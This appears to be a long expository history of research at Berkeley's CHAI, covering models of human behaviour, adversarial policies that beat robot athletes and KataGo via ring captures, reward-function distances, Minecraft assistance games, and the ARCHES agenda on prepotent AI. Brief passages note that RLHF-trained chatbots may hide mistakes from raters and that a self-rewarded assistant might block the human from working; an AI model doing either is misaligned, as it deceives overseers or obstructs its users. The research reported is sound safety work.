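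Simulating the past did help with a harder skill, balancing on the front leg. The new method learned this fairly well from a single snapshot, and the simpler method did not produce anything like it. But the backward models were hard to train. The state of a real house reflects years of choices, and in the balancing test the models simulated at most ten steps into the past.

### Cooking with a human partner

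A machine can become very strong at Go through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. If a human opponent then plays worse than the copies did, the machine only benefits. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that self-play is much riskier when the players share a goal. In their example, a machine acts as if its partner will choose well and tries for an outcome worth 8 to both of them. The partner chooses badly, and they get 1, the worst result available.

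To test this, they built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps. The five kitchens include a cramped room where the cooks easily collide and one where neither cook can make a soup alone.

The researchers compared three main ways to train an artificial cook. In self-play, the cook practiced with a copy of itself. In population-based training, three cooks practiced with each other, and altered copies of the best regularly replaced the worst. In the third method, the cook practiced with a model of a human player.

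They built this model from recordings of pairs of people playing together, with 12 to 17 usable games for each kitchen. They used half the data to train a network to copy what people did, and then trained the artificial cook alongside that network. They used the other half to build a second model, which stood in for a human partner when they tested the cooks in simulation.

The cooks that had practiced only with artificial partners did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the simulated human. They had trouble matching even a program that just copied human moves. The cook trained with the human model did much better. A cook trained with the same model that served as the test partner did better still, which shows how much the first human model's inaccuracy hurt performance.

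The researchers then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with one kind of artificial cook. The cook trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it beat the cooks trained by self-play ($p = .01$) and population-based training ($p < .01$), though by less than in simulation. In some kitchens, a person playing with this cook scored significantly higher than pairs of people did.

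The games suggested why the self-play cook had trouble working with people. In one kitchen, it used only the top pot, so it waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, where the cooks circle a central counter, it usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The cook trained with the human model could lead or follow. Real people also learned to work around the artificial cooks' habits, which the simulated human couldn't do. This probably helped the self-play cook most.

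The advantage over self-play is less certain than the main result suggests. The researchers removed 41 of about 300 games after looking at the data, some because the recordings were broken and others because the players weren't trying to cook. Many of these uncooperative players seemed to be testing the machine by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance ($p = .06$), while the advantage over population-based training remained. Excluding uncooperative players is defensible in a study of cooperation, but a machine working with people outside the experiment would encounter some of them.

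Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model helped only because it was less predictable than a self-play partner and so exposed the cook to more situations. They thought this unlikely, because population-based training should have given some of the same benefit and did not. But they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

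Later work has made that possibility more plausible. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four kinds of artificial cook. One of them, CoMeDi, was trained with artificial partners that followed a variety of conventions for sharing a kitchen. In the kitchen with the central counter, people scored higher on average with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25 ($p = 0.045$). This result weakens the case that a machine needs recordings of human play, but supports the broader point that practice with copies of itself is not enough.

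However, the training partners have to vary in the right ways. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a human partner prefers to make tomato soup, but an artificial cook trained with a pool of skilled partners added onions to the tomatoes and ruined the order. Every partner in the pool had been trying to maximize the game's score, so none had a different preference. The proposed remedy is to train with partners who have such preferences, even when these lower the score.

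The game became a standard test. *BCR-DRL* (2024) still used the human models Carroll's team had built, and in *CooT* (2025), people played with seven different artificial cooks in each of three kitchens.

### Similar routes and a robot arm

Dragan's field, human–robot interaction, had long treated people as imperfect and tested its models on volunteers. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), which Fisac and Dragan co-authored, is an example. It won the award for best technical paper at the field's main conference that year. The Air Force and the National Science Foundation funded it. Carroll's study and both of Shah's from 2019 list Open Philanthropy among their funders.

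The study identified a fault in Boltzmann rationality unrelated to human bias. Suppose two equally good routes lead around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The model predicts that half of people will go left. If there are two more routes on the right, almost identical to the one already there, the model treats them as separate options and predicts that only a quarter will go left, although the left route hasn't changed. This problem arises constantly in robotics because a robot arm can move along infinitely many paths, most of them very similar to others.

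The researchers' alternative, LESS, divides the weight of each route by a measure of how many similar routes there are:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi, \bar{\xi})\, d\bar{\xi}}.$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the reward of route $\xi$, and $s$ measures how similar $\xi$ is to another route $\bar{\xi}$. Three nearly identical routes then count as roughly one.

They tested the prediction online with 77 people. In the group that saw one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent chose the left. From this the Boltzmann model predicts that, with three good routes on the right, the share should fall to

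$$\frac{0.475}{0.475 + 3 \times 0.525} \approx 0.23.$$

LESS predicts no change. About 15 of the 37 people in the second group (41 per cent) chose the left, while Boltzmann predicts 9 and LESS predicts 18. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though with so few people the test would probably not have detected a modest error in LESS.

The team then had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. In one task, people were asked to keep the mug close to the table, and in the others, to keep it away from a laptop or their own body. Since nobody can list every path the arm might have taken, the robot compares each demonstration with a sample of alternatives. The researchers measured how much the robot's conclusions changed from one sample to another.

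For the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the older model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the older model was more consistent. They attributed this to the older model giving too much weight to a few unusual demonstrations, which can make a robot consistently wrong. The experiment could not show which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

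### What remained of the nearly rational human

These studies made it hard to defend noisy rationality as a description of how people behave. Its predictions could change when a designer added a redundant option, and in the grid worlds a robot that assumed it could miss a fifth of the available reward. The Overcooked trial was evidence against the stronger assumption that a partner will play as well as the machine does, since training with even a crude copy of human play prepared the machine better than relying on that assumption. But rough rationality remained useful as a starting point. Shah's learning method failed without it when no rewards were known, and his method for inferring preferences from the state of a house relied on it throughout.

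These studies mostly treated irrationality as an obstacle to learning what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case where it helps. Two prizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so a robot watching her learns nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she prefers, so a robot that knows she is an optimist can tell which one it is. If the robot assumes she is rational, it may conclude that she doesn't mind falling in.

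## 2019 to 2021: deep learning experiments and continuing theory

Carroll's team thought self-play was much riskier in cooperative games than in competitive ones. But in May 2019, five months before the *Overcooked* paper, another CHAI group had described a simulated robot that beat a well-trained opponent in a competitive game by lying on the floor.

In that work, the researchers looked for ways to make a trained network fail. It involved no human with hidden preferences and no reward function for a machine to infer. Over the next three years, several CHAI students studied trained networks directly, while others, and sometimes the same people, continued to work on theory.

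### An opponent that never stands up

Changes to a picture that are invisible to a person can make a neural network misclassify it. But an attacker can rarely edit another system's input directly. A pedestrian, for example, can't alter the pixels in a self-driving car's camera, though she can step into the road or wave her arms. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could fool a network just by moving around in front of it.

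They used four contests between robots in a physics simulator: a runner trying to get past a blocker to a finish line, a penalty kick, a sumo match between humanoid robots, and a sumo match between four-legged "ants". A different research group had trained players for these contests by self-play, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, and had published the trained players. Each player receives the positions of its own joints and its opponent's as input.

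Gleave and colleagues froze one of these players, the victim, and trained a new opponent, the attacker, against it. Because the victim no longer learned, the attacker could treat it as part of the environment, which turned the two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It could observe the victim's actions but not the numbers inside the victim's network. Training took 20 million steps, at most 3 per cent of the victim's own training, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

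The new blocker learned to drop to the ground in a contorted heap rather than block, and the runner fell over without being touched. It won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. The attacking goalkeeper never stood up either. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls loses at once, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

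To test whether any strange opponent would have had this effect, the researchers tried one that moved at random and one that lay limp. Both won less than 1 per cent of the running and sumo contests. They won 30 to 50 per cent of the penalty kicks, so an attacker needed less skill to do well in that game.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it in the runner's input with a fixed value, so that the blocker always appeared to be standing near its starting place.

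| Games won by the blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% or less |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but was almost completely protected against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw, since physically getting in the way would have worked against a blind runner too. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but this runner had not learned to ignore an opponent lying on the floor.

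The attack worked much less well on the ants. An attacking ant controls 15 of the numbers its victim sees, while a humanoid controls 24, so the result fits the theory that networks with more inputs are easier to fool. But the ants' four legs also make them harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The evidence is also limited because the running contest, which gave the clearest results, had only one published runner to attack.

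The obvious defense was to train the runner against its attacker. This cut the attacker's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10, but the runner lost its ability to deal with ordinary blockers. Mixing ordinary blockers into the training largely fixed that. The researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had, by lying down where the runner would trip over them. The researchers found it encouraging that the visual trick had apparently stopped working, though the runners were still vulnerable to new attacks.

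### The same attack on superhuman Go programs

The simulated athletes were not very good by human standards, and a much stronger player might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Dennis, Levine and Russell were again co-authors, and the paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2023.

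In Go, players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo learned by self-play. Before each move, it uses its network to search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more positions. The attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but could not see its weights.

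The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained another attacker against the patched program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end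 consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

Amateurs easily beat this attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats any amateur who doesn't know the trick. This cycle is unusual because Go players normally fall into a ranking in which the stronger beat the weaker.

The attacker had unusual advantages, since its training used 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own and it could consult KataGo's network freely. It also won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other superhuman programs it had not trained on. However, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attacker's method by studying its games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a KataGo bot that someone else ran, and he also won after giving it nine free stones. Other players have since beaten several top programs in the same way.

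From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. After more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the weakness. They tested later versions of KataGo, which had received over twice as much of this training, and also trained their own version through nine rounds. In each round, an attacker looked for a way to win and KataGo then learned to stop it. New attackers beat both the later versions and the one the team trained.

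| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds | A ring around a very small group | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds | A long ring with many stones open to capture | 81% at 512 visits |

The last of these attackers used less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program. The defenses helped somewhat, since attackers won less often when the defended programs searched more deeply. But even after a great many examples, the programs could not reliably avoid the ring trap, which a novice can avoid after being warned about it. Each program learned to resist the rings it had practiced against but still lost to slightly different ones.

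Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which detects local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program still lost to ring attacks. Having ruled out the network design as the cause, they suspected self-play, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides would avoid.

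### Mazes that are hard but possible

An adversary can also be useful in training. Suppose a developer wants a robot that can find its way through any building, but can't list every building in advance. She could train it on random floor plans, but randomly placed walls almost never form a corridor. If she instead has an adversary design the floor plans and rewards it whenever the robot fails, it will block the exit.

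Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, solved this by adding a second robot on the adversary's side. The adversary builds a maze, both robots attempt it, and the adversary receives the difference between their scores, called the regret:

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{ally}) - U(\text{student}).$$

The method, called PAIRED, rewards the adversary with the ally's score minus the student's. If the ally scores 0.8 and the student 0.1, the adversary earns 0.7. In an impossible maze both robots score 0, so the adversary earns nothing. A robot scores more for reaching the goal quickly, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that its ally can solve and the student can't. As the student improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

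The researchers tested the students in mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts at each. In one called Labyrinth, students trained with PAIRED reached the goal 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students whose adversary was trained only to make them fail and 0 per cent for those trained on random layouts. In a harder maze the figures were 18 per cent, 0 and 0. The PAIRED students did much better than the others in both mazes, but still failed most of the time. PAIRED was also hard to train. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) proposed changes, including a bonus for less predictable behavior, to help it match newer methods that reuse earlier training levels.

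A gift from BERI, the charity that also hired engineers for CHAI, funded the 2020 work, and Google Research paid for the computing. The paper also draws on an old rule for decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities, which is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues proved that the student follows this rule if the three players reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and its ally coordinate perfectly. They also proved that the rule picks a policy that succeeds whenever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and success is clearly better than failure.

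### Looking for parts inside a network

Filan had begun with theory about agents that rewrite their own goals, but his main project at CHAI in these years was to find out whether trained neural networks divide into parts. If they do, people might be able to check the parts separately, as an engineer checks a car's battery and fuel pump, and find a weakness like KataGo's without training an attacker.

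Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a map in which neurons are towns and the strength of each connection is the width of a road. An algorithm divides the map into 12 groups, $X_1$ to $X_{12}$, trying to put strongly connected neurons together. The score is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)},$$

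where $W$ is the total strength of the connections that leave a group and $\operatorname{vol}$ is the total connection strength of all its neurons. If a tenth of every group's connection strength led outside, the score would be 1.2. Simple untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so around 86 per cent of it led outside and they had almost no separate parts.

Some grouping arises by chance whenever connections differ in strength, so the researchers shuffled each network's connections at random many times and compared the real network with the shuffled versions. Six well-known image recognition networks, all trained by other people, were more clearly grouped than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions.

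Smaller networks gave mixed results. A mid-sized network trained on small color photographs was usually more grouped than its shuffled versions, but only if the researchers had both silenced neurons at random during training and deleted weak connections afterwards. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported that half of the ten networks trained on such photographs without random silencing were less grouped than all of their shuffled versions. In those earlier experiments, the researchers also trained networks on random images with random labels. The networks that memorized the labels developed groups, but most of the others did not, which suggests that the groups come from learning.

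Even the grouped networks were "still rather monolithic", in the words of the 2020 version. The score also depends only on connection strengths, so it can't show whether a group has a recognizable function. One experiment gave indirect evidence that some do. Some networks had to recognize two small pictures side by side and add their labels, while others were shown two pictures of the same kind, so looking at either one was enough. Relative to shuffled versions, the networks that had to add labels were more grouped.

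### Measuring a learned reward function

Gleave's other main project of 2020 was closer to CHAI's original problem. The usual way to check a reward function learned from a person is to train a robot on it and observe the robot's behavior. If the robot behaves badly, the reward function may be wrong or the training may have failed. If it behaves well, the reward function may still contain errors that don't matter yet. For example, if an owner likes soup best, then salad, then cat, but the robot has learned to rank cat above salad, it will serve soup until the soup runs out and then serve cat.

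Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compared reward functions directly. The difficulty is that two functions can look different and still recommend the same behavior. Doubling every reward changes nothing. Neither does adding a hint that pays the robot for getting closer to the shop and charges it the corresponding amount for moving away. In general, $R_A$ and $R_B$ are equivalent if

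$$R_B(x,a,y) = \lambda R_A(x,a,y) + \gamma h(y) - h(x),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the situations before and after action $a$, $\lambda$ is any positive number, and $h$ assigns a hint value to each situation.

Their measure, EPIC, first removes the hints. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in situation $x$ and ending up in a random situation, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over random situations. EPIC replaces each reward with

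$$R(x,a,y) + \gamma m(y) - m(x) - \gamma \bar{m}.$$

Any hint in the original reward cancels against the same hint in the averages. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of possible moves, which makes scale irrelevant, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Equivalent functions have distance 0, opposite ones 1, and uncorrelated ones about 0.71. *STARC* (2023) gave a geometric version of this distance. If both adjusted functions are drawn as arrows of length one, $D$ is half the distance between their tips, provided the calculation uses the same sample of moves throughout.

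The researchers proved that a small distance limits how much a robot can lose by following the wrong function. The limit is

$$\frac{16K\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D,$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards and $K$ grows if the sample underrepresents moves the robot will actually make. This is reassuring in principle and very loose in practice. With nine situations, four actions and a uniform sample, $K$ can be as large as $9^2 \times 4 = 324$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance is then multiplied by more than 500,000, before taking the size of the rewards into account.

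The experiments gave better evidence that the measure is useful. The researchers trained four reward models in a simple maze, using a computer program in place of human teachers. They then trained robots on each model in a maze with the wall moved. The table gives each model's distance from the true reward, measured first on random moves and then on a mixture of random and expert moves. A distance closer to zero is better.

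| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixed moves | Score in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, positions only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, positions and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
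| Decoy | 0.017 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

The distances separated the two good models from the two bad ones without any robot entering the new maze. The researchers designed the decoy to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so when the sample contained only random moves, EPIC rated the decoy better than any of the learned models. EPIC detected the flaw only when the sample also included expert moves, which got past the wall. EPIC can therefore miss errors in places nobody checked, as can testing a robot.

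### Four Minecraft tasks without a score

In a maze, researchers know the true reward and can use it to check what a machine has learned. Shah and his colleagues wanted tasks with a reward function that nobody could write down. For a competition called BASALT, they chose four tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, build a scenic waterfall, pen up animals without disrupting a village, and build a house that suits the village. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), they deliberately left out reward functions, which an earlier related competition had supplied for every task. For each task, teams received an English description and recordings of people doing it, and they could collect other kinds of human feedback.

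People judged the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition by watching videos of two programs attempting the same task and picking the better one. A rating system turned thousands of these choices into scores. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that about 300 people registered, but only ten teams entered programs for all four tasks, fewer than the sister competition attracted.

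The top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while a simple program that copied the recordings scored −0.21. The winners came first because of the waterfall task, on which they scored 2.81. On the other three tasks together, they did only slightly better than the simple program. They had labeled about 82,000 images by hand to train a network to recognize things like caves and water, and had written many of their program's routines themselves. The runners-up relied entirely on a new method for imitating the recordings. The third team trained a reward model on comparisons between clips, but ran short of time and had a program make the comparisons by fixed rules. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time but didn't visibly improve the behavior of the team's entry, so the team left it out.

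All three teams learned from people, but none of the winning programs used human comparisons to learn a reward. Even on the cave task, which the organizers expected to be the easiest, the best programs succeeded far less often than people, and no team made much progress on the house task. The next competition, described in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), asked teams to start from large pretrained models and improve them with human feedback.

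### The theory that continued

CHAI's theoretical work continued throughout this period alongside these experimental projects. Critch, for example, co-authored both the 2021 study of network groups and the maze-design paper, but spent much of his time on theory.

One line of theory concerned a robot with several owners. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) studied Pareto-optimal plans, which nobody could improve for one owner without making them worse for another. Each owner judges a plan by her own beliefs.

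Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot and start with equal say. Ann is 90 per cent sure that the shop opens on Sundays, and Ben thinks the chance is 30 per cent. A Pareto-optimal plan can maximize the average of Ann's expected benefit, by her beliefs, and Ben's, by his. Once the robot gets to the shop and makes an observation $o$, the weight on each owner's wishes becomes proportional to

$$w_i\, P_i(o),$$

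her original weight times the probability she gave to what the robot saw. If the shop is open, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.3, so Ann now has 75 per cent of the say. If it is closed, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.7 and Ben has 87.5 per cent. Both will accept this in advance, because each expects to gain influence. The robot's priorities then shift over time towards whoever predicts the world better, and an owner with poor judgement could end up with almost no say in her own home. The problem of several owners was still current at CHAI in 2020, when it was the main subject of Russell's spring course.

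A second line of work tried to unify the many ways of learning what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, pointed out that a demonstration, a comparison, a shove and a press of the off switch can all be read as choices among options. To learn from a choice, the robot needs a list of the options the person had and the robot behavior each one implies. It can then treat the person as noisily rational, meaning more likely to choose an option the higher the average reward of the behavior it implies.

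Suppose a robot is carrying the cat to the oven and its owner switches it off instead of letting it continue. If she loves the cat, letting the robot continue is worth −5 to her, compared with 0 for switching it off, and she switches it off 99 per cent of the time. If she cares only about dinner, continuing is worth +1, and she switches it off 27 per cent of the time. A robot that initially considered both equally likely should now be 79 per cent sure that she loves the cat. The same formula applies when a person shoves the robot or gives a demonstration, but the options she chooses from are different. It also has the weaknesses of noisy rationality, including the sensitivity to redundant options that Dragan's own team showed that year.

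In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and several CHAI colleagues asked the more basic question of whether assistance games offer anything that ordinary reward learning does not. In ordinary reward learning, a robot first learns a reward function and then acts on it, whereas in an assistance game it does both at once. Suppose a robot's owner is out and it doesn't know whether she wants soup or stew. Both need chopped onions, so the robot in the assistance game chops them now and asks which she wants when she gets home. It also has no reason to ask about preferences that won't affect dinner. The disadvantage, as with CIRL from the start, is that planning and learning together takes much more computation.

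The broadest theoretical work of the period was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda that Critch and David Krueger published in June 2020. It introduces the idea of **prepotence**. A prepotent AI system would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it once it was deployed. The definition doesn't include intelligence or goals, so it could apply to many kinds of AI, including a collection of systems that nobody thinks of as a single agent.

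Critch and Krueger then assess 29 existing research directions by how much each might help humanity survive. They ask how many people a system serves and how many systems are involved. Most of the theory of assistance games covers only the simplest case, one person with one machine. The agenda includes topics on which CHAI students were already running experiments, such as transparency and preference learning, and others that still needed basic concepts. Critch and Krueger warn that none of the 29 is certain to make people safer, because someone could deploy a major advance in any of them without enough forethought or oversight.

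## After 2021: the graduates, the center and its program

### Where the first students went

Two of the sixteen early students became professors, five went to AI companies, and five went to nonprofits. The table groups all sixteen by the positions CHAI listed for them in September 2026.

| Kind of work | Number | Who and where |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2 | Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Fisac (Princeton) |
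| AI companies | 5 | Shah and Dennis (Google DeepMind), Toyer and Watkins (OpenAI), Milli (Meta) |
| Nonprofits | 5 | Gleave and Gates (FAR.AI), Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Chan (METR), Filan (MATS) |
| Other work | 2 | Gilbert (chief executive of Hortus AI), Kurutach (Cruise, a self-driving car company) |
| Still listed as doctoral students | 2 | Carroll, Freedman |

Gleave founded FAR.AI, which does safety research. METR tests what the most advanced AI models can do, and MATS matches newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors.

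The grouping is approximate because CHAI updates its directory unevenly. Filan's entry, for example, gives his job at MATS and also describes him as a current student.

Hadfield-Menell and Fisac are the best-known academics of the group, but only one in seven of its members who have left Berkeley went into academia. The two entered in 2013, before the rest of the group. Sadigh, who entered a year before them, also became an academic and now teaches at Stanford. Not only the early entrants became academics, however. Russell reported in 2023 that Andrea Bajcsy, a recent CHAI graduate outside the sixteen, had become a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

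Of the fourteen graduates who have left, nine have jobs that are clearly about safety: the two professors, the five at nonprofits, Shah on DeepMind's technical safety team and Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team. Milli's work at Meta is closely related and includes measuring how social media ranking algorithms affect people.

### Students of the students

Hadfield-Menell's home page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, lists him as an associate professor at MIT, where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. Because so many prospective doctoral students contact him, he asks them to fill in a form instead of emailing, and he typically can't meet them before they apply.

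One of Hadfield-Menell's students, Stephen Casper, has already become a professor. Casper worked with CHAI and co-wrote Filan's study of groups inside neural networks, then took his doctorate at MIT. Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Casper* names Hadfield-Menell as his adviser, and MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)* now lists him as an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard. Julian Yocum, who also studied under Hadfield-Menell at MIT, started a doctorate at CHAI in 2024.

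Fisac joined Princeton in August 2020 after working at the self-driving car company Waymo. Princeton Engineering's *Jaime Fernández Fisac* lists him as an assistant professor. His Safe Robotics Lab lists six doctoral students, at least three of whom have finished. Kai-Chieh Hsu defended his thesis in May 2024, Haimin Hu in August 2025 and Zixu Zhang in April 2026. Their research is close to Fisac's original field of control and robotics. Another student, Kaiqu Liang, works on robots that use language and on how AI systems learn from human feedback.

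The Safe Robotics Lab also has some of CHAI's old supporters. In November 2023 it thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for supporting its continuing collaboration with BERI.

Growing a field through doctorates is slow. Hsu graduated eleven years after Fisac had started his own degree.

### Ten to the power of 400 houses

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals, usually on small grids where the human wanted something like lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number above $10^{400}$. Cassidy Laidlaw had started at Berkeley in 2020, the year of CHAI's largest intake, and his co-authors included Russell and Dragan.

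They wanted an alternative to **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, a standard way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people judge a chatbot's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If people miss a mistake, they may reward an answer that hides it. The chatbot also has little reason to ask what a user meant, because people usually judge a single answer at a time. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user really wants, so fooling the user doesn't increase the reward, but asking a well-chosen question can.

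The team built their game on Minecraft. A human player sees a translucent blueprint of a house, and the assistant does not. They work in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, where each cell holds one of nine materials or air, and both can move, place blocks and break them. If $d$ is the smallest number of placements and removals needed to finish the house, both players receive

$$R = d(\text{before}) - d(\text{after}).$$

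A correct placement or removal earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

The team first tried PPO, a popular algorithm that learns behavior directly from reward. A PPO player could easily build a house when it knew the blueprint, but it was no help as an assistant. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from doing the work in order to do it itself.

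AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions based on that prediction. It extends AlphaZero, the program that became superhuman at Go and chess through self-play and search. That kind of search requires predicting what follows each move and estimating the move's value. In an assistance game, both depend on a goal the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero's neural network therefore predicts the human's next action and, for every cell, the probability that each type of block belongs there. Like AlphaZero's network, it also suggests moves and estimates how well the game is going. During training, the network learns from the true blueprints and a simulated human's actions.

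Suppose the network is 80 per cent sure that an empty cell should contain brick. Placing brick there is worth on average

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6.$$

If it is only 40 per cent sure, the average is −0.2, and the assistant does better to watch longer. It can dig a foundation while knowing little about the house, but it needs more specific information to add the final decorations. The assistant depends heavily on what it has already seen. When the researchers removed the network's memory of earlier moves, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25 per cent to about zero.

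The assistant also needed a simulated human to practice with, so the team had to decide how to model people, a question CHAI's students had studied in 2018 and 2019. The team recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models of human play. The two models that only maximized reward, one of which approximated noisy rationality, predicted people's actions worst. They also built much faster than people, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. Models that copied the recordings predicted people's actions well but built too slowly.

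The team settled on a model that planned ahead while staying close to the copied behavior. After ten minutes it had built 75 per cent of a house on average, compared with 80 per cent for people and 41 per cent for the copying model trained on the same recordings.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained two other assistants. One learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's next action and acted only when it was confident, like a code editor completing a programmer's line. The other started from that network and learned to imitate the experienced human helper. This step corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, in which a chatbot learns from example answers before RLHF begins. The table gives averages for houses that none of the assistants had seen in training.

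| Assistant | Simulated human | House completed | Human's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copying | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO, best version | Copying | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | Copying | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| None | Copying and planning | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Prediction only | Copying and planning | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then fine-tuning | Copying and planning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
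| AssistanceZero | Copying and planning | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the better simulated human about 27 per cent of her work. It did just as well against the copying model with search switched off during the test, so its advantage over PPO did not come from searching at that stage.

These results are weaker evidence about chatbots than the comparison with RLHF might suggest. The researchers did not test full RLHF, partly because people cannot easily judge whether a single step left was more useful than a step up. The fine-tuned assistant also had only nine sessions with the human helper to imitate, although the team tried 540 combinations of settings to make the best use of them.

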